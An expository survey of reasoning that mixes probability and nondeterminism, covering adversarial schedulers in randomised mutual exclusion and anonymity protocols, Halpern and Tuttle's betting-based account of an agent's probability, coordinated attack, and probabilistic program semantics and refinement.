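The reasoning is easiest to follow in a variant by Michael Ben-Or, where every lottery number and every label is either 0 or 1. *Proving probabilistic correctness statements* gives the following schedule:

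1. In the first round, process 1 takes one step and process 2 takes two. Process 2 doesn't win, so it must have drawn 0 and process 1 must have drawn 1. Process 3 then takes two steps and wins. Call this round's label 0.
2. In the second round, process 4 takes one step and process 1 takes two. If the label were still 0, process 1 would have kept its 1 and won. It doesn't win, so the label is now 1, and process 1 drew again and lost to process 4, which must have a 1. Process 5 then wins.
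3. In the third round, process 6 takes one step and process 4 takes two without winning. By the same reasoning, the label has changed back to 0 and process 6 has a 1.

Process 2 still has the label 0 and the lottery number 0 from the first round. Its label matches the current one, so it won't draw again, and its 0 can't beat process 6's 1. Process 2 therefore has no chance of winning the round if it gets a turn now, and the scheduler determined this without access to any variables.

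Rabin's version has more possible numbers, so the scheduler can only infer which ones the processes probably have. In a preparation phase, when the resource is free, the scheduler gives one process a single step and then gives two steps to each of s other processes. If no process gets the resource, the first one probably has a high number, because it beat all the others. The scheduler sets this process aside and repeats the procedure, using values of s from n/32 to n/2, until it has half of all the processes in reserve. Their numbers are spread over the range where the highest number in a later round is likely to fall.

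While the resource is busy, the scheduler then lets the process to be excluded, the victim, and the other unreserved processes draw their numbers. When the resource becomes free, the scheduler gives the reserves their turns first. About one in 100 reserves has a stored label that matches the new one and so keeps its old number. If that number equals the highest on record, the reserve takes the resource before the victim gets another turn. With enough reserves, this is almost certain. The scheduler still gives every process occasional turns, as the usual fairness condition requires.

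*Proving probabilistic correctness statements* shows that the victim wins the round with probability at most e⁻³² + cⁿ, for some constant c below 1. The first term is about 1 in 80 trillion. The proof's rough constants put c very close to 1, so the second term is still about 1% for a million processes, but it is negligible for ten million. With ten million processes, Rabin's claim would give the victim at least a 1 in 15 million chance. The bound therefore proves that the algorithm falls far short of Rabin's claim in very large systems, but it doesn't establish how unfair the algorithm is in smaller ones.

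A larger shared variable doesn't help much. With r labels instead of 100, about one reserve in r still has a matching label by chance. To prevent the attack, r would have to grow roughly in proportion to n, which would remove the advantage over algorithms without randomness.

### A condition the scheduler can exploit

Rabin's claim had another problem, which would remain even if every process drew a new number in every round. The claimed probability of 2/(3m) depends on the number of competitors, and the scheduler can influence that number.

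Suppose process 1 draws while the resource is busy. Once the resource is free, the scheduler gives two steps to process 2, then two to process 3, and so on, returning to process 1 only after all the others. For any m from 2 to n − 1, the round has exactly m competitors only if process m wins it. So the probability that process 1 won, given that there were m competitors, is 0. Process 1 can still win if all the others fail, but the round then has n competitors.

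Saias concludes more generally that if a guarantee has the form "given B, C has probability at least p under every adversary", the worst adversary acts as if it knew in advance that B would happen. Conditioning on B can therefore give the adversary information that it couldn't have obtained by watching the system.

The guarantee of 2/(3m) holds for a slightly simplified algorithm if every competitor draws a new number and if the scheduler gives each of them a step before the resource becomes free. The scheduler then can't change m in response to the draws, and the competitors are equally likely to win.

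Kushilevitz and Rabin (1992), in *Randomized mutual exclusion algorithms revisited*, accepted the criticism and repaired the algorithm. The new version holds the competition for each round before that round begins, and it resets old values directly instead of relying on random labels. The number of values its shared variable needs grows as the square of log n, still much more slowly than n.

This saving is possible only because the scheduler can't see everything. In *Termination of Probabilistic Concurrent Programs*, Hart, Sharir and Pnueli (1983) assumed that the scheduler knows the complete past. They proved that, in certain cases, randomised mutual exclusion protocols then need a shared variable about as large as deterministic protocols do.

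### Schedulers that leak secrets

In cryptography, a scheduler that sees everything can make a secure protocol look insecure. *Making Random Choices Invisible to the Scheduler* (Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, 2007) describes a receiver that tosses a fair coin to decide which of two senders to accept a message from. The receiver then emits the signal "ok", which is the same in both cases and so shouldn't reveal who the sender was.

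Now suppose two attackers are waiting for the signal and only one can receive it. If the scheduler sees the coin, it can deliver the signal to attacker A when the first sender succeeds and to attacker B when the second does. Anyone who sees which attacker responds then knows who sent the signal. This example has the same structure as the first two-variable program, with the sender as x and the attacker as y.

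*Quantitative Analysis of Information Leakage in Probabilistic and Nondeterministic Systems* (2011) points out that real schedulers can't see the components' internal secrets, so a protocol that leaks in a model with an all-seeing scheduler may be safe in practice.

A scheduler that sees the results of private coin tosses also makes their timing matter when it shouldn't. In another example from Chatzikokolakis and Palamidessi, a process receives a 0 or a 1 and accepts only one of them, depending on a private toss. If it tosses after receiving the value, it accepts with probability 1/2. If it tosses first, the scheduler can always deliver the acceptable value. They solve this by writing the scheduler into the program and letting it select steps only by label, so it can't treat two branches with the same labels differently.

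Canetti and colleagues restrict the scheduler by grouping actions into *tasks*. For example, sending the first message of a protocol is one task, whatever the message contains. A schedule is a list of tasks fixed in advance. When a task's turn comes, the system performs the one action in it that is possible, or skips the task if there is none. In the anonymity example, "signal A" and "signal B" would be separate tasks, and their order can't reveal the sender because it can't depend on the coin.

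But real attackers respond to what they observe, so Canetti and colleagues model the attacker as a component of the system that sees only the messages other components send it. In their example, a sender picks two random bits, b and s, announces b and keeps s secret. Receivers 0 and 1 each send an acknowledgement through the attacker. If receiver b's acknowledgement arrives first, the sender reveals s.

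The attacker waits for b and won't deliver the other acknowledgement before acknowledgement b. The fixed schedule can list "deliver 0", "deliver 1" and "reveal", in that order. If b is 1, the first task isn't possible yet, so the system skips it and delivers acknowledgement 1. The attacker therefore learns s with probability 1, even though the schedule is set in advance. If "reveal" comes before "deliver 1", the probability is only 1/2. A security claim has to hold for every schedule, so this protocol fails.

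This separation lets designers leave harmless details open, such as whether a component tosses its coin before or after an input arrives. Fixing such details can hide real differences. Canetti and colleagues cite a comparison of three cryptographic channels that are equivalent in a purely probabilistic model but, once nondeterministic choices are included, are equivalent only for a very specific class of schedulers.

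### Choosing the class is also a judgement

Halpern and Tuttle avoided a prior because nothing in the system's description supported one. A critic can object that choosing a class of adversaries requires the same kind of judgement. For the program that tosses first, the guaranteed probability of a match is either 1/2 or 0, depending on the class the modeller chooses. That is a larger difference than any prior could make for Vardi's coins.

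The choice of adversary class has a probabilistic meaning. An adversary that can't see x has to satisfy a = b, which makes y independent of x. This excludes most joint distributions of x and y, even though the modeller has assumed nothing about how likely y is to be true.

One reply is that engineers can often check this assumption. They can trace which messages reach a scheduler and encrypt or isolate the rest. A designer usually has no comparable way to make users type 1 with probability 0.3.

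The modeller can also err on the side of caution by allowing too many adversaries. A guarantee that holds for every adversary in a large class holds for every adversary in a smaller class within it, so the extra adversaries can weaken the guarantee but never make it false. With a single prior, the modeller can only replace it with another, and the new guarantee may be too high or too low. A set of priors has the same advantage as a class of adversaries, because a cautious modeller can enlarge it.

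If the class includes all-seeing schedulers, the anonymity protocol has no useful guarantee, and randomised mutual exclusion can lose its advantage. The modeller therefore has to exclude some adversaries, and may exclude the wrong ones. For instance, if a process takes longer to finish when its secret bit is 1, the order of events unintentionally depends on the secret. A model that fixes the schedule in advance can miss this leak unless it includes the timing difference.

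So the objection is partly right. Factoring out the nondeterministic choices still requires judgement, but about what information can affect each choice rather than how likely it is. That judgement can also be difficult, as Rabin's case shows, because he said what the scheduler could see but misjudged what it could infer. Once the class of schedulers was precise, Lynch and Saias could settle the matter with a proof, without anyone having to agree on how likely any particular schedule was.

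## What odds an agent inside the system should accept

The guarantees so far apply to a whole system before it starts. An agent partway through a run has seen some events and missed others, and it may have to act on the probability of something that has already happened. Halpern and Tuttle define this probability in terms of the bets the agent could safely accept.

Halpern illustrates the problem with a fair coin. Agent 1 tosses it and sees how it lands. Agents 2 and 3 know that the coin is fair but can't see the result. What probability should agent 2 now give to heads? One answer is 1/2, because that was the probability before the toss and agent 2 has learned nothing since. The other is that the probability is either 0 or 1, because the coin has already landed, but agent 2 doesn't know which.

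In *Knowledge and Probability*, van der Meyden writes both answers as formulas. In the first, agent 2 knows that the probability is 1/2. In the second, agent 2 knows that it is either 0 or 1, but doesn't know which. Each formula is true in some consistent model, so logic alone can't settle the question. Halpern and Tuttle's answer depends on who takes the other side of the bet. The probability is 1/2 against agent 3, who is equally ignorant, and 0 or 1 against agent 1, who saw the coin.

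### The betting game

In Halpern and Tuttle's game, an opponent j offers agent i a bet on some fact. If i accepts, i pays one dollar and receives the payoff that j named if the fact is true. Agent i follows a simple rule with a threshold α, which is to accept any payoff of at least 1/α dollars. With α = 1/2, for example, i accepts two dollars or more. If the fact has probability p, a payoff of exactly 1/α gives i an expected gain of

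p × 1/α − 1,

which is zero or more exactly when p is at least α.

The rule can be risky for i because j can base the offer on private information. Halpern and Tuttle call the rule *safe* if i's expected gain is never negative, whatever strategy j uses for making offers. Their main theorem is that the rule is safe against j exactly when i knows that the fact has probability at least α. This probability is calculated over the situations that both i and j consider possible within one adversary's tree, where a situation is a run together with a time.

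We can see why the theorem holds by dividing the situations in one tree that i can't rule out into groups, one for each thing j might have observed. If the fact has probability at least α in every group, then every offer i accepts has an expected gain of zero or more, whichever group j is in. If some group has a probability of only p < α, then j can offer a payoff of 1/α dollars in that group and a payoff too small for i to accept in all the others. Agent i then bets only in that group and loses an average of 1 − p/α dollars per bet.

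For the coin, agent 3's information doesn't divide the situations, so a two-dollar payoff on heads is safe. Agent 1's information divides them into "heads" and "tails", so agent 1 can choose to offer the bet only after seeing tails, and no payoff is safe. A Dutch book, by contrast, exploits inconsistent prices and requires no inside information.

A Bayesian could object that agent 2's degree of belief in heads is 1/2 in both cases, and that only the meaning of an offer changes. If agent 1 offered two dollars on heads after every toss, agent 2 would break even on average by accepting, even though agent 1 always knows the result. The danger comes from allowing agent 1 to use any strategy without assigning probabilities to the strategies, which in effect makes the strategy another nondeterministic choice. The theorem is therefore more convincing as an account of which bets are safe than of what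 agent 2 should believe.

### Why each probability stays within one tree

For agents who know the time, van der Meyden calculates the probability of a fact partway through a run as the conditional probability of the runs in which the fact now holds, given the runs that the agent can't rule out. If the agent also remembers everything, it updates its previous probability at each new time by conditioning on what it has just learned.

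The formula needs a probability distribution over the runs, and only runs in the same tree have one. In Vardi's example, an observer who sees neither the input bit nor the coin can't rule out either tree. Heads has probability 1/2 in the tree for input 0 and 2/3 in the tree for input 1. The observer knows only what holds in every tree that remains possible, and therefore knows that the probability of heads is at least 1/2.

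A $1 bet that pays $1.60 on heads shows the problem with combining the trees. It loses 20 cents on average if the bit is 0 and gains about 7 cents if the bit is 1. In a combined space, the bet would be acceptable if the bit were 1 with probability at least 0.75, but the description doesn't give a probability for the bit. The separate trees show that this bet isn't safe and that one paying $2 would be.

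Halpern and Tuttle therefore divide the runs for two different reasons. They have to separate Vardi's trees because nobody has given odds for the input. They divide the runs of a single fair coin toss only when the opponent knows how the coin landed.

### Better-informed opponents

An opponent's knowledge of the outcome can fall anywhere between nothing and everything. Suppose someone rolls a fair die out of the agent's sight, and the agent considers a bet that the result is even. An opponent who knows only whether the result is low (1, 2 or 3) or high (4, 5 or 6) already has an advantage, because the probability of an even result is 1/3 if the roll is low and 2/3 if it is high.

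| What the opponent knows | Probability of an even result | Smallest safe payoff for $1 |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing about the result | 1/2 | $2 |
| Low or high | 1/3 or 2/3 | $3 |
| The exact result | 0 or 1 | None |

Giving the opponent more information can widen the range of probabilities but never narrow it. When new information splits a group, the group's old probability is a weighted average of the new ones, so at least one new probability is no higher than the old one and at least one is no lower. An opponent who knows no more than the agent doesn't split the groups, so the agent can use its own conditional probability.

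Before Halpern and Tuttle, researchers defined an agent's probability in several incompatible ways. Halpern and Tuttle showed that these definitions correspond to bets against different opponents. One definition conditions on the entire state of the system, which corresponds to betting against an opponent who has seen everything so far. Under this definition, past events have probability 0 or 1, while future coin tosses keep their usual odds.

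The system with the die contains no nondeterministic choices. Its range of 1/3 to 2/3 comes entirely from the difference between what the observer and the opponent know. But the range for Vardi's coins remains even if the opponent knows no more than the observer.

### Choosing when to bet

An agent without a clock faces a further problem. Suppose someone tosses a fair coin ten times while the agent waits in another room, unable to tell how many tosses have taken place. The agent considers a bet that the latest toss landed heads. The probability of this is 1/2 after any particular toss.

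But whoever chooses when the bet takes place may be watching the coin. If they want the agent to lose, they can wait for the first tails and call for the bet then. The agent wins only if all ten tosses land heads, which has probability 1/2¹⁰, or 1 in 1,024. If they want the agent to win, they can wait for the first heads, and the agent then loses only if all ten tosses land tails. The probability that the latest toss was heads therefore lies between 1/2¹⁰ and 1 − 1/2¹⁰, even though it is 1/2 at every fixed time. To be safe, the agent should accept a one-dollar bet on heads only if it pays at least $1,024.

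Halpern and Tuttle treat the choice of time as a third adversary. The first adversary settles the system's nondeterministic choices, the second offers the payoff, and the third selects one moment for the bet in each run that the agent can't rule out. The third adversary's choice can affect the odds the agent should accept even if the second adversary knows no more than the agent. If the agent has a clock and knows that the third toss has just happened, only one moment in each run fits what it knows, so the third adversary has no choice to make.

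The range is wide only because the timing of the bet has no assigned probabilities. If a roll of a ten-sided die, independent of the coin, determined which toss the bet followed, the probability of heads would be exactly 1/2.

*Sleeping Beauty Reconsidered* (Halpern, 2018) applies the same framework to a well-known philosophical puzzle. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her once, on Monday. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, give her a drug that makes her forget that waking, and wake her again on Tuesday. The puzzle is how confident she should be, when she wakes, that the coin landed heads.

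Halpern and Tuttle's approach gives heads a probability of 1/2, because the two runs are equally likely and waking up doesn't rule out either. An alternative approach gives each waking the probability of its run and then rescales the total to 1. The three possible wakings each start with 1/2 and end up with 1/3. Only one of them follows heads, so heads gets 1/3.

Bets can support either 1/2 or 1/3, depending on how many she makes. If she bets once per experiment, a ticket that pays a dollar on heads is worth 50 cents. If she has to buy a ticket at every waking, she buys one after heads and two after tails. At a price of x dollars, her expected gain is then (1 − x)/2 − 2x/2, which is zero when x is 1/3. The third adversary selects only one moment in each run, so Halpern and Tuttle's game matches the case where she bets once per experiment.

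Halpern presents a variation that makes 1/3 harder to accept. The coin now lands heads with probability 0.99, and tails leads to 9,900 wakings. The reasoning behind 1/3 would make Beauty about 99% confident of tails every time she wakes, although she was almost certain of heads beforehand and knew she would wake either way.

Halpern blames such puzzles on the lack of a clock, because an agent who forgets nothing but doesn't notice time passing can face the same three indistinguishable situations. Many economists had blamed them on forgetting.

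### Coordinated attack

Halpern and Tuttle's last application is the coordinated attack problem, in which two generals succeed only if both attack or neither does. General A tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, A sends ten messengers to general B and then attacks. Each messenger independently has a 1/2 probability of arriving, and B attacks if at least one arrives. If the coin lands tails, A sends no messengers and neither general attacks.

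The plan fails only if the coin lands heads and all ten messengers disappear, which has probability 1/2 × 1/2¹⁰ = 1/2,048. Over all runs, coordination succeeds more than 99.95% of the time.

Halpern and Tuttle compare two versions of the plan. In one, B sends a messenger back to report whether any news arrived, but A attacks after heads regardless of the report. If all ten of A's messengers disappear and B's messenger gets through, A attacks even though it is certain that B will not. This happens in one run out of 4,096. The other version leaves out the report. Both versions lead to the same attacks, so they have the same overall probability of success, but in the second version neither general is ever certain of failure.

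We can check this from each general's position in the version without a report:

- **A, after heads:** At least one messenger reaches B with probability 1,023/1,024, so A is 99.9% confident of coordination.
- **A, after tails:** Neither general will attack, and A knows it.
- **B, after a messenger arrives:** Both generals will attack, and B knows it.
- **B, after no messenger arrives:** The conditional probability of heads is (1/2,048)/(1/2 + 1/2,048) = 1/1,025. B is therefore 99.9% confident that A isn't attacking either.

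The plan improves when A receives less information only because A ignores the report in the first version. If A called off the attack after bad news, the generals would fail only if the report was lost too, so the probability of failure would fall to 1/4,096. A would also never attack while certain of failure. The example shows that a high success rate over all runs doesn't guarantee sensible behaviour within each run, but it isn't an argument against sending reports.

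An even stricter requirement is that the generals should be confident of coordination when betting against someone who has watched every messenger. The version without a report doesn't meet it, because an opponent who has seen all ten messengers disappear knows that the attack will fail. Any plan that can fail violates the requirement in the runs where it does, so the generals need a plan that never fails. The classic impossibility result for coordinated attack shows that if all the messengers may disappear, the only such plan is never to attack.

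The coin and the messengers all have known odds, so the differences between these requirements again come only from information.

### How confident an agent is when it acts

Zamir and Moses extend this analysis by asking how the overall success rate of an action relates to the agent's confidence each time it acts. They use the agent's own conditional probability, which is the right one for a bet against someone who knows no more than the agent.

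In their flag example, Alice wants Bob to fire whenever she does, and he does so with probability 0.99. When she fires, she is in one of three positions, depending on what she has heard back from him. With probability 0.891 she has received a "Yes" and is certain of success. With probability 0.1 she has received nothing and is 99% confident. With probability 0.009 she has received a "No" and is certain of failure. Her average confidence is

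0.891 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.99 + 0.009 × 0 = 0.99,

exactly the probability of success.

Zamir and Moses prove that this equality holds whenever an independence condition is met. Roughly, given the agent's information, learning that it performs the action must not change the probability of the fact. The condition holds if the agent's information determines whether it acts, or if the fact depends only on the past and present. It can fail when an agent acts at random. Suppose an agent tosses a coin to decide whether to press a button, and the fact is "the agent is not pressing the button". Just before the toss, the agent gives this fact probability 1/2, but the fact is false whenever the agent presses the button.

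An action can meet a required success rate even if the agent is rarely that confident when it acts. Zamir and Moses construct a case in which an action succeeds if a hidden bit is 1. Suppose the bit is 1 with probability 0.95. In 1% of all runs, the agent receives a message that it could get only if the bit is 1. In the other 99%, it receives an uninformative message, and its confidence is 0.94/0.99, or about 0.949. The action meets a 95% requirement over all runs, but the agent is at least 95% confident in only 1% of them. Forbidding the agent to act below 95% confidence would prevent nearly all of those actions.

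The shortfall in this example is tiny, and a second result shows that large shortfalls must be rare. If the action succeeds with probability 1 − ε², then with probability at least 1 − ε the agent is at least 1 − ε confident when it acts. If an action succeeds 99% of the time, for example, the agent's average doubt when it acts is 0.01. If its doubt exceeded 0.1 in more than 10% of cases, the average would be above 0.01. So when the agent acts, it is at least 90% confident at least 90% of the time.

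These theorems apply to each tree separately, after an adversary has fixed the nondeterministic choices. But an agent that doesn't know which tree it is in may be unable to work out its own confidence.

### Removing the odds

In the two generals example, suppose a commander tells A whether to attack, and nobody can assign a probability to the order. There are now two trees, one for each order. The generals coordinate with probability 1,023/1,024 if the order is to attack, and with certainty if it isn't. The plan is still reliable in both trees, and A, who knows the order, is as confident as before.

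But if no messenger arrives, B's lower probability of coordination drops from 1,024/1,025 to 0. In the tree where the commander orders an attack, A attacks alone and coordination fails. In the other tree, neither general attacks and coordination succeeds. B can't rule out either tree and, as with Alice's flag, nobody has odds for which one is actual.

The plan therefore looks excellent before the run and terrible to B partway through it. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Updating Sets of Probabilities* (2007) describes a similar contrast as two games against a bookie, who chooses a distribution from a set either before or after the agent makes an observation. If the bookie must choose the order before the run, the generals' chance of success is at least 1,023/1,024, but a bookie who can wait until B has heard nothing can choose "attack" and make failure certain.

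Removing the odds from message delivery has a larger effect. In a version of the problem by George Varghese and Nancy Lynch, an adversary picks the starting inputs and decides which messages arrive over a fixed number of rounds, R. The processes have to choose 0 if any input is 0, and 1 if every input is 1 and every message arrives. The adversary can't see the processes' coin tosses and die rolls, which are the only events with odds.

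In Varghese and Lynch's algorithm, one process rolls a fair R-sided die and attaches the result, called the key, to its messages. Each process also tracks its *information level*. *An Epistemic Analysis of Random Coordinated Attack* (Lehnherr and Rajsbaum, 2026) shows that this level corresponds to how many layers of "everybody knows that everybody knows" the messages have established. A process chooses 1 if it has learned the key, has learned that all the inputs are 1, and has a level at least as high as the key.

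The adversary can leave one process at level 4 and another at level 3 by losing the right messages, but it can't make their levels differ by more than one. These two processes disagree only if the key is 4. The adversary can't see the key, so the probability of disagreement is at most 1/R, or 10% with ten rounds. Varghese and Lynch proved that no algorithm could do better than 1/(R + 1). Lehnherr and Rajsbaum raised this limit to 1/R, which matches what this algorithm achieves.

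With known odds, ten messengers were enough to reduce the generals' probability of failure to 1/2,048. If an adversary decides which messages arrive, reaching the same probability takes 2,048 rounds.

Lehnherr and Rajsbaum calculate probabilities after the adversary has chosen the inputs and which messages to lose, and they give each process knowledge but no probabilities of its own. Halpern and Tuttle's framework explains why such probabilities would often be unhelpful. Suppose a process finishes at level 4 and sees that the key is 4. It chooses 1, but it may not know whether the other process also reached level 4. That depends only on which messages the adversary lost, so within each tree the probability of agreement, given what the process has seen, is 0 or 1. The process therefore can't safely bet on agreement at any payoff, even though the algorithm guarantees agreement with probability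 at least 1 − 1/R in every tree.

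## Programs that mix the two kinds of choice

A model checker analyses a finished system. Programmers also want to build programs in pieces and rewrite one piece at a time, knowing that the whole still works. To do this they rely on laws, like a + b = b + a in arithmetic. In a language with both nondeterministic and probabilistic choice, several laws that seem obviously true conflict with each other.

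Here a ⊓ b is a nondeterministic choice between a and b, and a ⊕ b is a fair coin toss between them. The law P ⊕ P = P looks safe, because the toss should make no difference if a program does the same thing on heads as on tails.

### A coin between two copies

Take the meaning of a program to be the set of distributions it can produce, one for each way of settling its nondeterministic choices. The program a ⊓ b then has two distributions, "certainly a" and "certainly b". Now put a coin toss in front of it:

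(a ⊓ b) ⊕ (a ⊓ b).

This program contains two nondeterministic choices, one after heads and one after tails. If the adversary picks a in both cases, the result is certainly a, and if it picks b in both cases, the result is certainly b. But it can also pick a after heads and b after tails, which gives each outcome probability 1/2. The toss therefore adds a third member, a ⊕ b, to the set, and the law fails.

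The extra member also causes a problem when we run programs in sequence, because a program's meaning would depend on how we bracket its steps. Suppose a program tosses a coin to set x to 1 or 2, then sets x to 0, and then runs a ⊓ b. If we combine the first two steps, x is certainly 0, and the last step gives "certainly a" or "certainly b". If we combine the last two steps instead, we get a program that offers a or b from any value of x. Running it after the toss lets the adversary choose separately for x = 1 and x = 2, so a ⊕ b appears again.

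We can add the missing averages to the set, so that a ⊓ b includes a ⊕ b. We can also give up the law and treat the toss as making a real difference. Or we can change what the meaning of a program records, for example by counting how often each outcome occurs.

### Closing the set under averages

*Probabilistic models for the guarded command language* (He, Seidel and McIver, 1997) adds probabilistic choice to Dijkstra's language. Claire Jones's earlier model had probabilistic choice but no nondeterministic choice, so programmers couldn't use it to develop an algorithm from a specification that leaves details open.

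In the model that He and colleagues prefer, a program assigns a set of distributions over final states to each starting state. Every set must be convex, so P ⊓ Q contains the results of choosing between P and Q with a coin of any bias from 0 to 1. He and colleagues describe it as "a probabilistic choice with unknown probability".

A coin between two copies of a ⊓ b now produces only averages that a ⊓ b already contains, so the law P ⊕ P = P holds and the brackets no longer matter. As with randomised adversaries, the added averages don't change the lower or upper probability of any event. But the model can't describe an adversary that is unable to randomise.

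A coin also distributes over a nondeterministic choice in this model:

P ⊕ (Q ⊓ R) = (P ⊕ Q) ⊓ (P ⊕ R).

The law with the two symbols swapped fails. He and colleagues compare two programs that set a variable to 1, 2 or 3:

(1 ⊕ 2) ⊓ 3 and (1 ⊓ 3) ⊕ (2 ⊓ 3).

In the program on the left, 1 and 2 always have the same probability, because only the fair coin decides between them. In the program on the right, the adversary can pick 1 after heads and 3 after tails, which gives 1 a probability of 1/2 and 2 a probability of 0. The program on the right can produce every distribution the one on the left can, and others.

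### Calculating what a program guarantees

Annabelle McIver, Carroll Morgan and their colleagues developed a method for calculating guarantees directly from a program's text. It extends Dijkstra's method, which works backwards from a goal to the condition that ensures it. For example, Hehner calculates that "add 1 to x" achieves x > 5 exactly when x > 4 beforehand. The extended method replaces the yes-or-no goal with a nonnegative quantity E that depends on the final state. It then calculates the lower expectation of E for each starting state, counting runs that never end as 0.

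Write G(P, E) for this guaranteed value. The main rules are:

- If P sets x to some expression, G(P, E) is E with that expression in place of x.
- If P runs first and Q second, the guaranteed value is G(P, G(Q, E)).
- If a coin picks P with probability p and Q otherwise, it is p × G(P, E) + (1 − p) × G(Q, E).
- For P ⊓ Q, it is the smaller of G(P, E) and G(Q, E).

The rules follow from the sets of distributions. After a coin toss, the adversary can minimise each branch separately, so the overall minimum is the weighted average of the two minima. For P ⊓ Q, the added averages again do not change the minimum.

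Consider a program with three lines:

1. A fair coin sets x to 1 or 4.
2. A nondeterministic choice either adds 2 to x or doubles it.
3. A biased coin resets x to 0 with probability 1/4, and otherwise leaves it alone.

We can find the expected final value of x that this program guarantees by working backwards from line 3. Before line 3, the expected final value is 0.75x. Before line 2, the guaranteed expected value is the smaller of 0.75(x + 2) and 0.75 × 2x. For x = 1, these are 2.25 and 1.5, so the guarantee is 1.5. For x = 4, they are 4.5 and 6, so the guarantee is 4.5. Line 1 makes x = 1 and x = 4 equally likely, so the guarantee for the whole program is (1.5 + 4.5)/2 = 3.

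The worst adversary doubles x when it is 1 and adds 2 when it is 4. An adversary that couldn't see x would have to do the same thing in both cases, and the expected value would be at least 3.375. The calculation therefore assumes an all-seeing adversary. For angelic choice, we take the larger value in line 2 instead, which gives 4.125.

To get the lower probability of an event, we let E be 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. As with the lower probabilities in the three-state system, the guarantee for a sum is at least the sum of the separate guarantees, and can be greater. McIver, Meinicke and Morgan call the general property behind this "sublinearity" in *Security, probability and nearly fair coins in the Cryptographers' Café*. Sublinearity is the numerical form of a rule in Dijkstra's method that a program which ensures two conditions separately also ensures both together.

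### What an implementation may change

A specification describes what a program is allowed to do, and an implementation *refines* the specification if it does only what is allowed. For He and colleagues, this means that from every starting state, the implementation's set of distributions is contained in the specification's. Refining a program can't lower any guaranteed value, because the minimum over a subset is never lower than the minimum over the full set.

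An implementation can therefore narrow the nondeterministic choice a ⊓ b by always doing a, always doing b, or tossing a coin of any bias to decide between them. But it must keep any stated probability, so replacing the fair coin in a ⊕ b with one that picks a 60% of the time violates the specification.

He and colleagues allow one exception, for programs that may run forever. If a specification gives a and b probability 0.45 each and leaves a 0.1 chance of never finishing, an implementation may move that 0.1 to a, to b or to both, so a fair coin flip between a and b is acceptable. This treats running forever as the worst possible behaviour, so a program that certainly never finishes has the same meaning as one that might do anything.

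No physical coin is exactly fair, so a specification that demands exactly 1/2 may be impossible to meet. McIver and colleagues combine the two kinds of choice by describing a nearly fair coin as a nondeterministic choice between a coin with probability (1 − ε)/2 of heads and one with probability (1 + ε)/2. With ε = 0.1, any coin whose probability of heads is between 45% and 55% refines this specification.

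Some protocols hide a secret bit behind a coin toss and reveal only whether the two match. An event with probability (1 + ε)/2 has bias ε. If the coin and the secret are independent, the bias of a match is the bias of the coin showing 1 times the bias of the secret being 1. For example, if the secret is always 1 and the coin shows 1 with probability 0.55, they match 55% of the time, so someone who watches many runs can tell that the secret isn't evenly balanced. A fair coin has bias 0, so it matches the secret half the time whatever the secret's bias, and the matches reveal nothing about the secret.

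Refinement becomes harder when part of a program stores data privately. McIver and colleagues compare two modules that return true or false on request. Fork chooses when it receives a request, while Spade chooses in advance, stores the result in a private variable, and prepares the next one after each request. A programmer can safely replace Fork with Spade if the choices are nondeterministic, but the standard proof fails if they are coin tosses. If another part of the program contains a nondeterministic choice, the model's adversary can read Spade's stored result and make that choice match the next toss every time. With Fork and a fair coin, the two match half the time. McIver and colleagues conclude that even ordinary modular programs need a way to hide information once they include coin tosses.

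### Proving facts about whole distributions

The calculus produces one number per calculation, so to show that a program simulates a fair coin, we would need one calculation for heads and another for tails. The logic in *A Demonic Outcome Logic for Randomized Nondeterminism* describes several outcomes at once. Each claim has one condition on the distribution before the program runs and another on the distribution afterwards, and the second must hold whatever the adversary does. An example condition is "x = 1 with probability 1/3 and x = 2 otherwise".

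The logic uses He and colleagues' sets, which are closed under averages, so that proofs about two pieces of a program can be combined into a proof about running them in sequence. If a coin toss comes before a nondeterministic choice, the prover must split the proof into heads and tails and treat the choice separately in each case. Otherwise the prover could reach the false conclusion that an adversary who has seen a fair coin guesses it correctly only half the time.

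The logic also allows "or" in statements about a single state but not in statements about distributions. Suppose x is 1 or 2 with probability 1/2 each. The condition "x is always 1, or x is always 2" holds in each half of this distribution but not in the whole. If the logic allowed such conditions, the law that flipping a coin to choose between two identical copies changes nothing would fail for conditions, even though it holds for programs.

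The logic is most useful for loops. In one example, a walker starts at a position from 1 to 5. In each round, the walker moves one step towards 0 with probability 1/2, and otherwise the adversary puts the walker anywhere from 1 to 5. The loop ends at 0. The adversary can choose 5 every time, but five steps in a row always reach 0, and they have probability 1/32. The probability that the loop is still running after 500 rounds is therefore at most (31/32)¹⁰⁰, or about 4%, and it approaches 0 with more rounds. The logic generalises this argument into the rule that a loop ends with probability 1 if some bounded measure of distance falls in each round with at least a fixed positive probability. If the choice between the step and the adversary's move were nondeterministic instead of random, the loop might never end.

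The three larger case studies are the Monty Hall game, a search program for logical formulas, and a program that simulates a fair coin using one whose bias an adversary keeps changing. The search program ends with probability 1 even if an adversary makes some of its decisions. The coin program resembles John von Neumann's method of tossing a biased coin twice, counting heads-tails as one result and tails-heads as the other, and starting again if both tosses match. If heads has probability p on both tosses, each result has probability p(1 − p). An adversary who changes p only between pairs of tosses can therefore delay the result but can't favour either side.

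The logic allows only finitely many options in a single nondeterministic choice, so a program can't pick an arbitrary whole number in one step. It also comes without a proof that its rules can prove every true claim, even for programs without loops.

### The missing distributive law

One might look for a standard way to combine sets with distributions before closing the sets under averages. Computer scientists often model nondeterminism with the *powerset* construction, which forms sets of outcomes, and probability with the distribution construction. Each has a trivial case, either a set with one member or a distribution that makes one outcome certain. Each also has a way to flatten nested cases, which turns a set of sets into their union and a distribution over distributions into their weighted average.

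There is no *distributive law* here, meaning a rule that would turn every distribution over sets into a set of distributions while respecting these operations. Such a law would resemble the arithmetic rule that turns a product of sums into a sum of products, and would let the two constructions work together in one language. In *No-Go Theorems for Distributive Laws* (2020), Zwart and Marsden give a short proof that no such law exists, which they trace to Gordon Plotkin through a 2006 paper by Daniele Varacca and Glynn Winskel.

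Suppose such a law existed, and let S be the set of distributions it gives for a fair coin between the sets {a, b} and {c, d}. The law must give consistent results when we rename outcomes.

1. Rename c as a, and d as b. The coin is now between {a, b} and {a, b}, so the set is certainly {a, b}, and the law must return "certainly a" and "certainly b". Every distribution in S must therefore have put all its weight on a and c, or all of it on b and d.
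2. Rename c as b, and d as a, instead. By the same reasoning, every distribution in S puts all its weight on b and c, or all of it on a and d.
3. Together, these conditions mean that every distribution in S makes a single outcome certain.
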